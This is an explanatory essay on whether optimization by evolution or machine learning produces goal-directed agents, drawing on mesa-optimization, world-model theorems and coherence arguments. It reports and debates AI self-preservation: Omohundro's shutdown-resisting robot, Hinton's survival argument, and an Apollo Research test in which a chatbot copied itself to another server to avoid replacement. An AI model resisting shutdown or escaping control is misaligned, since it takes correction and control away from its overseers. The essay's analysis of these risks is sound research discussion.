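# Whether strong optimization produces goal-directed agents, in evolution and in machine learning

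## What is being claimed about optimization and goals?

Natural selection and machine-learning training are both optimization processes, meaning searches that keep the candidate designs that score best on some criterion. In natural selection, the candidates are heritable variants in a population, and the criterion is fitness, roughly how many surviving offspring a variant leaves compared with its rivals. In neural network training, the candidates are settings of the network's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and the criterion is a score on training tasks. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the score, moves all the parameters a little in the improving direction, and repeats.

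Evolution and machine learning have both produced very competent systems. Researchers disagree about whether strong pressure for competence tends to produce agents that look ahead and pursue a goal, or collections of rules and drives that each work in the circumstances that shaped them.

The two processes are alike enough for one equation to cover both. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes a single step of either as

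$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of traits or parameters, and $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The matrix $M$ rescales that slope, $b$ covers biases such as momentum from earlier steps, and $\xi$ is random noise. For natural selection, $M$ is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection, however much a change would help. Biologists had a similar equation in the 1970s, Russell Lande's $\Delta\bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W}$, which gives the change in average traits as genetic covariances times the slope of log average fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls this "literally gradient ascent".

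Frank offers his law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, which limits its use in a dispute about goals. The equation describes a design only by how its performance varies with its parameters, and this relationship can be the same for designs that plan and designs that follow fixed rules.

### The criterion and the goal

The criterion a process selects on need not be a goal of anything the process produces. *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, but Deep Blue searched a tree of possible chess moves that included nothing about fame.

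In biology, too, the cue an organism responds to can differ from the advantage that selection acted on. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses freshwater plankton, which rise and sink through the day as the light changes. Light is the main cue they respond to, but selection probably acted on something that goes along with light levels, such as escape from predators. The plankton don't have to represent predators for this to work. *The Problem*, a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, makes the same point about people. Selection was for fitness, and people ended up liking sweet and fatty flavors that once went with good nutrition.

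In the stricter sense, a goal belongs to the system that acts. Behavior is goal-directed when the system chooses an action because of its expected result and that result's current value to the system. AI researchers call a trained system a mesa-optimizer if it searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own, which may not match the training score.

Biologists have a formal reason for talking as if organisms pursued fitness. *Direct From Darwin* recounts that Alan Grafen used the mathematics of selection to prove that selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were solving a problem of maximizing fitness. A biologist may say that worker honeybees eat the eggs other workers lay because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. But Okasha says the bee does not really want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behavior too rigid for such a want to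 be the cause.

### When biologists speak of goals

*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) separates two questions that biologists often run together. The first is whether a system is a candidate for having goals. The proposed test is to imagine isolating the entity, returning it to a random place in its normal environment, and seeing whether it can maintain itself and reproduce. Honeybee colonies pass, since they survive when beekeepers move their hives, and so do most whole organisms and many single cells. A human gene fails because the cell copies it only when it is in the right position in the genome. A heart also fails unless a surgeon reconnects it. A system that passes is teleological only in a weak sense, because physics and chemistry could in principle still explain everything it does.

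The other question is whether mentioning a goal helps an explanation, and it can help even with things that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" is shorthand for a book-length account of fluid dynamics and cell biology. Bourrat and Barron call this kind of explanation teleonomic and the stepwise, mechanistic kind algorithmic. They warn that people come to take the shorthand literally, or rely on it where it misleads. For example, biologists used to believe that worker bees serve the queen, and so missed a more complicated situation in which the workers collectively control her.

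Others require less for a system to have goals. *Mind Everywhere*, a defense of attributing goals widely in nature, requires only persistence and plasticity for the simplest forms of intelligence. The system must keep heading for an end state and be able to get there by different routes. Groups of cells meet this standard. Okasha doubts that behavior alone can show whether a system has a goal. Behavior leaves open which end state is the goal, and an animal can pursue an end state it can't reach, as when a salmon swims for a home stream that has dried up. He finds it more promising to look for an inner representation of the end state that helps cause the behavior.

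Bourrat and Barron deliberately don't address representation, so their test identifies something other than the ability to look ahead. Bacteria pass the test, while a chess program, though outside their subject, would fail it for reasons unrelated to how well it plays.

Okasha also requires what he calls unity of purpose, which bears more directly on the dispute. A biologist who treats a whole organism as an agent with a goal assumes that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall end, its fitness. The corresponding unity in a person requires that the person's goals not clash too badly and that their actions tend to further those goals.

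Organisms sometimes lack this unity. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant X chromosome whose genes prevent the fly from making any sperm with a Y chromosome. This leaves the fly with far fewer viable sperm, but the trait evolved anyway because it benefits the chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke still forages, which benefits the ant. But every evening it also climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, and this benefits the fluke. Such cases are partial exceptions, because most organisms have evolved mechanisms that limit conflict among their genes. Okasha means unity among evolved functions and does not claim that it leads to unity in a human mind.

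### Planning, coherence and unified goal pursuit

Claims that selection produces "agents" usually involve at least one of three properties, and an argument for one is easy to mistake for an argument for another.

1. *Planning* is comparing the predicted results of possible actions before taking one. It requires a world model, an internal representation from which the system can predict the effects of actions.
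2. *Coherence* is consistency among choices that lets an observer describe them as maximizing one utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers.
3. *Unified goal pursuit* is the condition in which all of a system's behavior serves one stable set of goals.

Much behavior needs none of these. A heuristic is a rule that maps a limited set of cues to an action without comparing predicted results. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the current value of its result.

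Moths seem to circle lamps because they tilt their backs towards the light, though they look as if they want to reach it. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, made 477 field recordings covering ten orders of insects, and tracked moths and dragonflies in an arena using motion-capture markers on their backs. The insects flew mostly at right angles to the lamp rather than towards it, with their backs tilted towards it. Through most of the history of insect flight, the sky has been the brightest region in view, so an insect that tilts its back towards the brightest region stays upright. Beside a lamp, the same response steers the insect into a circle, and above a lamp it can turn the insect upside down and send it into the ground. When the researchers pointed a lamp up at a white sheet overhead to imitate a patch of sky, insects flew beneath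 the sheet on nearly straight paths. A simulation containing only the tilting response reproduced the erratic loops around the lamp.

The best current explanation of the moth's behavior is that it follows a heuristic of tilting its back toward the light. The heuristic is very consistent within its narrow range, and an observer could describe the moth as maximizing a utility function that assigns high values to having its back to the light. The moth would fit this description without predicting anything. Its traits may also have the unity of purpose that Okasha requires.

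Heuristics can also produce behavior that looks much cleverer. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, treats goal-directed behavior as a kind of delayed gratification, giving up short-term gains for larger ones later. *Portia* spiders seem to do this when they hunt, taking long detours around obstacles and losing sight of the prey on the way. Yet experiments that Okasha cites found no planning. At each moment the spider picks a direction based on whether it sees horizontal lines.

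A rat pressing a lever for food is harder to interpret, because a rat that presses from habit can look identical to one that presses because it expects food and wants it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha sets out, would count the pressing as goal-directed if it meets two conditions. First, it must depend on whether the food is currently a goal for the rat. Experimenters test this by making the food unattractive and seeing whether the rat stops working for it, a method called outcome devaluation. Second, the pressing must depend on the causal link between pressing and food, so that the rat can learn when a different action starts to produce the food. Dickinson argues that rats meet both conditions. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what.

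Suppose the rat passes and also plans, predicting exactly what each of three levers will deliver. It could still compare the predicted results and choose food A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function would fit these choices, since no numbers satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, so planning does not guarantee coherence. One attempt to connect the two uses coherence theorems, which are mathematical results about how such inconsistency can leave an agent worse off. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a line of thought that relies on these theorems to predict that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

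(Some researchers who measure AI models use "incoherence" for a different quantity, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts and not from a consistent mistake. The name error-incoherence keeps it separate. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has none of it.)

Coherence also doesn't guarantee unified goal pursuit. A rat with perfectly consistent food preferences might still freeze by reflex when it smells a cat. Its preferences might also change from one month to the next, so that they are coherent each month but reflect no stable goal. Even if a single utility function fit everything the rat ever did, it would be an observer's description, and it might fit only because the rat followed a dozen separate rules that never conflicted.

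Unlike the moth, Stockfish, the leading chess program, plans superbly. MIRI uses it as its example of goal-oriented behavior. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, and when something blocks its plan, it finds another. *Instrumental Robots* argues that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably meets a standard set of conditions for agency: it has states that depict how things are, it has states that specify how they should be, and it can act on the difference. The paper also stresses how easily a system can meet these conditions.

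Within a game, a chess program has something close to all three properties. But its unity is easy to achieve because it only ever does one kind of thing. The program won't resist if someone closes the laptop in a lost position, because it searches only over moves on the board. Omohundro (2008) predicted that a chess-playing *robot* would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, and attributed this to the nature of goal-driven systems in general. To resist, the robot would have to represent the off switch as something that affects its chances of winning and be able to do something about it, and skill at chess doesn't give it either ability.

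### Planning some things and planning everything

Suppose a general assistant contains a chess program. The assistant searches through moves when someone wants a game, compares routes when someone wants to travel, and handles most other requests by learned rules. It may plan very well, but it plans only for tasks that something else has selected, and it stops when the task ends. The task might come from a user's request or from a habit that the situation triggers.

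A system that plans everything towards fixed ends is much stranger than one that plans only within a given task. If its end were to save as many lives as possible, it would eat breakfast, answer letters and play chess only when it expected each to save more lives than anything else it could do with the time. It would choose its tasks, as well as the moves within them, to serve that end. Both systems might play the same game of chess, so a good game is evidence of planning but very little evidence about which system is playing.

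### What the two sides claim

One side holds that enough pressure for competence produces planners, and that capable planners hold on to their goals. The If Anyone Builds It essay describes a continuum from thermostats to beavers. A thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67°F keeps running the heater, while a beaver whose twigs keep breaking probably fetches a different kind of twig, though the essay acknowledges that the beaver example is speculation. Each improvement in prediction and search helps an animal overcome more obstacles, so selection can favor planning long before it is good by human standards.

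MIRI extends the argument to AI, arguing that solving problems over long time horizons is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", because a system that gets distracted or gives up will not finish. Neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

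The other side holds that most of the weighing of long-run results happens in the selection process, over generations or training steps, and need not be repeated by the organism or model that results. An animal can avoid whatever hurts without forecasting the effect on its number of grandchildren. Planning takes time and computation, so a competent system plans only for tasks where planning helps and otherwise relies on heuristics and drives that depend on context. On this view, greater competence means better heuristics and better planning within tasks, without a single goal that governs all of the system's behavior. In a Quanta Magazine reply to Hinton's argument, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, notes that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not begin by accumulating all the resources in the world.

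Both sides can accept that competent systems sometimes plan, so the useful observations are about how far planning and coherence extend and whether they grow with competence. To test for planning, an experimenter can change the value of a result, or block the usual route to it, without letting the system relearn. Quick adjustment across a widening range of tasks would favor the first view. Highly competent systems that still fail wherever a cue no longer signals the result it used to, as the moth does at the lamp, would favor the second. To test for coherence, researchers can offer the same outcomes in many settings and check whether one ranking fits the choices, and whether it fits better as competence rises.

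Unified goal pursuit is the hardest to observe. A system that sacrificed success at its task for a goal no one had mentioned, and did so again in unfamiliar settings, would support the first view. A system that planned only within its task, and whose dominant motive changed with circumstances, would support the second. The instructions given to a system can confound this test. In 2025, Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and he took this as a sign that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, and found that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs.

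## Why might selecting for success produce a system that plans towards goals?

The case for expecting planners starts from the trouble that stored responses have with new situations. A response that worked in one situation may fail in the next, and no system can store a response for everything that might happen. A system with a world model doesn't need to. It can predict where its possible actions lead, search for a sequence that ends in success, and do this in a situation it has never met before. The model may also take up far less room than the responses it replaces. So if success depends on handling many tasks, some of them new, and if planners turn up among the candidates at all, an optimization process will tend to keep the planners. (The economist Arthur Robson made a similar argument from novelty about natural selection.)

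Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that selecting for success might produce a system that plans towards goals. The If Anyone Builds It essay illustrates this with two drivers. One memorizes turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station. The other learns the street map and can plan a route without having driven it before.

### A table of moves and a map

Planning with a map can take much less storage than memorizing moves. Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid and has to reach any cell from any other by a shortest route. If it relies on memory, it needs a table that gives the first move for each of the 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of start and goal. (After that move, it looks up the entry for its new cell and the same goal.) A robot with a map only has to store which neighboring cells are connected. Each of the ten rows and ten columns contains nine links between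 neighbors, which makes 180 links. A short search program can work out all 9,900 first moves from them. On a 20-by-20 grid, the table grows to 159,600 entries and the map to only 760 links.

The map is also easier to correct. Suppose a wall runs down the middle of the smaller grid, with a single gap at the top, and someone closes that gap and opens another at the bottom. This changes two links on the map but makes at least 1,000 entries in the table wrong, because every trip from a cell beside the wall to a cell on the other side used to begin with a move towards the old gap or through it.

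But without the wall, the robot needs neither the table nor the map. On an open grid, the heuristic "move closer to the goal" always produces a shortest route, even for pairs of cells the robot has never encountered. The heuristic is more compact than the map and requires no search. Variety and novelty therefore don't favor planning by themselves.

Suppose the wall is back in place with the gap at the top, the robot stands against the wall in the fifth row, and its goal is the cell just on the other side. The shortest route takes nine steps: four up, one through the gap and four down. The first four take the robot farther from its goal, so a robot that only moves closer stays where it is, while a robot that searches the map goes round the wall.

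Even here, a robot can get there without planning if it follows the wall whenever it is blocked and turns back at a dead end. This takes 19 steps instead of nine if it happens to try downwards first. *Portia* spiders seem to make their detours in a roughly similar way, using a rule about horizontal lines rather than a plan. So planning is useful when obstacles defeat the simple rules and the wasted steps are a bigger drawback than the computation needed to search for a route.

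### When training might build a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes conditions under which training might produce mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that are themselves optimizers. Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it does the searching itself, guided by an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

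Hubinger and colleagues treat the choice between heuristics and search as a question of where to spend effort. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidates. Training can spend its bits on tuning responses in advance, or on building a search that the trained system will run later, when it knows which situation it is in. Suppose there are $N$ situations, each needing a completely different policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Training has $P$ bits to spend, and it costs $f(x)$ bits to build a system that can do $x$ bits of searching in each situation. The remaining bits of tuning have to be divided among all $N$ situations, so the best $x$ is the one that maximizes

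$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 10{,}000$ bits of optimization are available, and building a search that supplies $x$ bits in each situation uses $f(x) = x^2$ of them. The remaining bits go to tuning and are divided evenly among the situations. With two situations, tuning alone supplies 5,000 bits for each. The best choice is $x = 1$, which raises the total to only 5,000.5 bits per situation, so a search is hardly worth building. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone supplies 10 bits for each, while using all the bits to build a search supplies 100.

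Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The one to worry about is that different tasks need different rules. The open grid has 9,900 different trips, but one rule works for all of them, so $N$ in the model is 1. Search has an advantage when tasks vary in ways that no simple rule covers. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess and Go vary too much for that, and in 2019 the best programs for both combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written.

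Selecting for compactness can favor search even when the training task never varies. If the task is to get through one very long maze, a general path-finding procedure has a shorter description than a list of every turn. A training process biased towards short descriptions might then produce a system that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one. Neural network training does have some bias towards simple functions, though it is unclear how much this favors search in realistic training.

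Other conditions depend on the details of training:

- *Running time.* Search takes time whenever the system acts, so a penalty on slow answers favors heuristics worked out in advance.
- *Memory.* A system that can save intermediate results has more room to carry out a search.
- *Predicting people.* People search for ways to get what they want. A system that learns to predict them may need machinery for representing such searches, and could reuse that machinery for searches of its own.
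- *Reachability.* If half a search procedure is useless, gradient descent may never assemble a whole one, however well it would perform, because nearly every small step has to improve the score.

The most serious threat to the argument from novelty is the reachability condition, its assumption that planners turn up among the candidates. Yudkowsky and Soares think they do, because even a little planning is useful. In the If Anyone Builds It essay, they argue that if there were no gain in flexibility between a spider's brain and a human's, mouse brains would have stayed as small as a spider's and used as little energy. This is good evidence that the mouse's larger brain was worth the extra energy, but weaker evidence that planning was the reason, since sharper perception or a larger stock of heuristics could also make a bigger brain worthwhile.

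An example in the same essay shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. A *Sphex* wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect, then comes out to fetch the cricket. In 1915, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and that he could make her do this forty times. But a wasp from another colony of the same species took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. She may have learned that her old policy would keep failing, or, as the essay acknowledges, she may have had a higher-level rule for skipping a step when a routine stalls.

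Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them. So the argument from novelty and compactness, if it succeeds, shows only that training produces a system that plans, not that the system has coherent objectives.

### What a competent agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more rigorous argument for part of the conclusion, that the system will have a world model. It proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design and however it learned.

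The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It is a deterministic rule that chooses an action based on a history and a goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a set of alternative sequences, in which case completing any one achieves the goal. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

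Competence means satisfying a regret bound, which limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1 - \delta) \max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible policies. With $\delta = 0.1$, if the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

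The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it takes. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to learn this number from the robot's choices alone. The robot will push the door ten times, but first it must press one of two buttons. It succeeds if it presses the left button and the door opens at most $r$ times, or if it presses the right button and the door opens more than $r$ times.

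When $r = 6$, the right button wins with probability 0.65 and the left with probability 0.35, so a competent robot presses right. When $r = 7$, the left button wins with probability 0.62, so the robot switches. The switch occurs at the median number of openings, here seven out of ten, so the experimenter can infer that the probability of an opening is about 0.7. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ has to choose correctly both times, because the wrong button would make its chance of success more than a third lower than the best possible. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the experimenter can recover the full table of transition probabilities, which is a world model.

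The error in each recovered probability $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with even odds, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ on goals of depth 101 reveals the probability to within 0.075. The bound tightens with better performance and greater depth. But for very rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability, so an agent can be competent without learning about them.

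The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. An agent that only has to bring about some result on the very next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The best action may be the same whether it succeeds 30% of the time or 90%. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at such goals. With longer goals, the agent has to weigh one course of action against another, and this depends on the actual odds.

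Real agents rarely satisfy a regret bound on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that don't. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the method's accuracy. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

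Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the bound on every goal with a bound on average performance. Nayebi also shows that when part of the environment is hidden, an agent with low regret must keep a memory that separates histories that require different predictions. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction that none of its tasks depends on, so an agent selected on a narrow range of tasks may need only a narrow model.

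Richens and colleagues' theorem has less bearing on planning than their paper's title might suggest, because it concerns what information the agent's choices contain, not how the agent arrives at them. In the grid example, a complete table of the 9,900 first moves also contains the map, since two neighboring cells are connected exactly when the table's move from one to the other is the direct step. The robot that looks up its moves therefore has a world model in the theorem's sense, but it never plans. Richens and colleagues themselves say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Getting from the model to planning still requires the argument about compactness or evidence from inside trained networks.

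### Where the goals come from

The theorem has even less to do with whether an agent has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues compare it with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives the world model from a policy and a goal, so the experimenter supplies the goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise describes the agents in this line of work as mappings from a known task to a policy.

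The proof depends on the agent's readiness to pursue whatever goal it receives. The robot at the sticky door has to be as good at keeping the door shut as at getting it to open, depending on which goal gives it the better odds. A robot that pursued only open doors, and pressed the right button every time, would break the regret bound. An agent with a goal of its own could still satisfy the bound if it had some reason to cooperate, but the theorem gives no grounds for thinking that such a goal exists. Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizer differs because training builds in its objective. They imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red and might learn to seek either doors or red things.

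This leaves room for a system that plans very well but has no fixed goal. Asked which action would produce the most paperclips, and then which would produce the fewest, it would search equally well both times. Critics of what they call strong coherence, which means maximizing one fixed utility function, think real intelligent systems will look more like this than like single-minded maximizers. They point to animals. Fear, play and friendship presumably spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet animals seem to value them for their own sake, and how much each affects a decision depends on the circumstances. On this view, a trained system runs whatever computations went along with high scores in the past. Some of those computations may be searches, but training doesn't require them all to serve the same goal. The critics accept that a programmer could build a pure maximizer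 for a simple virtual world, but they don't think this gives us much reason to expect that a search for high scores would produce one.

Some defenders of strong coherence argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice its conflicting drives and revise them into something closer to a utility function. But it would do this only if its existing drives favored the change. A person who values friendship for its own sake, for example, has little reason to take a pill that replaces that value with a single simple goal. Other defenders say that a system with mixed motives could still build a more unified successor. That may be true, but it doesn't show that selection itself produces unified systems.

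Soares has a better reply, which develops MIRI's point that a system that gets distracted won't finish a long task. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* considers projects such as novel large-scale engineering, where new obstacles keep appearing. To finish, a system must return to the same target after each obstacle. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings. If a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples, it would be reasonable to start talking about its goals. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines wanting in much the same way, as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the same source, adds that developers have a practical reason to train for persistence. When AI models acted a bit lazy,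 the companies retrained them to push harder.

Soares is surely right that long tasks reward persistence, so "planning only within a task" is less of a limit than it sounds. A year-long engineering project involves budgets, negotiations, code and repairs, and the same target has to guide decisions in all of them. If the system treats an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle, as Soares fears, it could do a lot of harm within that year.

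A system can pursue a target for a year even if someone else set it, though. A builder may spend a year on one client's house, working around every delay, then spend the next year on another client's with the same persistence. Selection for finishing long tasks favors systems that keep a target until the task is done, but not obviously ones that pursue the same target in every task.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like their critics, expect a trained system to have many drives rather than a single goal. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might acquire a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, and most likely a whole collection of such preferences. The two sides disagree about what a capable system is pursuing when it works around an obstacle. If it is pursuing the client's request, it stops when the job is done. If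 it is pursuing the preferences left over from training, it will bring them to every job, and the better it gets at working around obstacles, the better it will be at satisfying them.

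## Do coherence theorems show that competent agents maximize one utility function?

Coherence theorems are mathematically sound, but they prove less than many people who cite them have assumed. An AI that carries a collection of leftover preferences from job to job will sometimes have to trade one against another, and it can do so wastefully. Suppose the barn-painting AI gives up some bright color on Monday to get smoother arm movements, then on Tuesday gives up all of that smoothness and more to get the same color back. It ends up with the same color as before and less smoothness. Some AI researchers expect waste of this kind to push any sufficiently competent agent towards maximizing one utility function, and they cite the theorems as proof.

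### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

The best-known of these results is the expected utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of nothing. The theorem uses four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
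- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, provided the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble that nearly always gives X is better than Y, and some gamble that nearly always gives Z is worse than Y. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds could compensate for them.

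An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$.

This means we can learn one number per outcome from a few choices, then use those numbers to predict the agent's choices between infinitely many lotteries. Suppose an apple has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a pear and a 60% chance of an apple, a pear has a utility of 0.6. We can then predict, without observing the choice, that the agent prefers a 50% chance of a pear to a 25% chance of an apple, because the expected utilities are 0.3 and 0.25.

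People don't always satisfy the axioms. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, which usually involves two choices. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires $0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0)$ and the second requires the reverse.

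The theorem doesn't imply that these people lose anything by choosing as they do, or that an agent satisfying the axioms calculates expected utilities. To show that inconsistency leads to losses, people usually use a different kind of argument, the money pump.

### Paying to go round in a circle

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. These preferences form a circle, like the rat's preferences among three foods. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and $10, and will pay ten cents to swap any fruit for one it likes better. It swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, paying ten cents each time. It now has an apple and $9.70, and after 33 such rounds it has an apple and ten cents.

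Decision theorists call the agent's strategy dominated, because keeping the apple and refusing every trade would have left it better off in at least one respect it cares about and no worse off in any other.

An agent that looks ahead can avoid this simple pump. If it knows that exactly three offers are coming, it can work out that swapping the quince for a pear will lead it to swap the pear for an apple. It likes quinces better than apples, so it pays ten cents for the quince and keeps it. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs more elaborate money pumps against violations of each of the four axioms, meant to exploit even agents that know every offer in advance.

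By 2008, Omohundro had made the general claim that a system's preferences can always be represented by a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. If he is right, and advanced AI won't keep wasting resources, then it will behave like an expected utility maximizer.

### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this conclusion is empty, because any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Suppose someone connects a random number generator to a robot's motors, and the robot does nothing but twitch. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the robot's next action, and define

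$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot would in fact do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot scores 1 at every step and would have scored less by doing anything else, so it perfectly maximizes $U$.

But the robot isn't trying to twitch. A robot with that goal might guard its power supply, because it can't twitch with a flat battery. This robot lets its battery run down, and $U$ then assigns maximum utility to lying still.

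The agent with the fruit can be defended in the same way. Having an apple after three trades is a different history from having an apple after none, and the agent might prefer histories with more trades. Grace compares this to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of the passenger, who is back at the starting point, but the passenger wanted the trip.

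One way to block the trick is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, such as which fruit and how much money the agent has. An agent that pays to trade in a circle is then worse off, because it ends up with the same fruit and less money. But this restriction isn't part of the theorem, and it excludes some sensible preferences, such as wanting to win a game without having cheated.

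Yudkowsky thinks Shah's objection misses the point. Developers usually grade an AI on its results during training, which would remove any preference for trading in circles. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about results, but it rests on how developers train AI, not on the coherence theorems. Shah could accept it, because he too thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI. He denies only that mathematics about consistency can show that an intelligent system must have goals.

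### Grace's case for a pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that no behavior is logically impossible for a coherent agent, but she argues that coherence can still make some behavior more likely, because a system's real preferences matter and not only the ones an observer could invent for it. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other is stuck there because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off.

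Her more realistic example is an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It pays $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes he can't attend. An observer could say that the program likes talking to gym salespeople. But if it wants a good membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards.

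Such waste gives the program a reason to revise its preferences, if it can. It also gives the program's designers a reason to revise them, and gives rivals that don't waste money an advantage. Grace works through only the first of these routes and expects the other two to be similar.

Grace also guesses that an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably revise this to a single figure, such as twelve, and is very unlikely to develop a passion for some exact sequence of red and blue balls. Consistency then makes the agent more effective, much as a company achieves more when it stops rotating through three chief executives with different plans. So she expects more coherent agents to look more goal-directed, though she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

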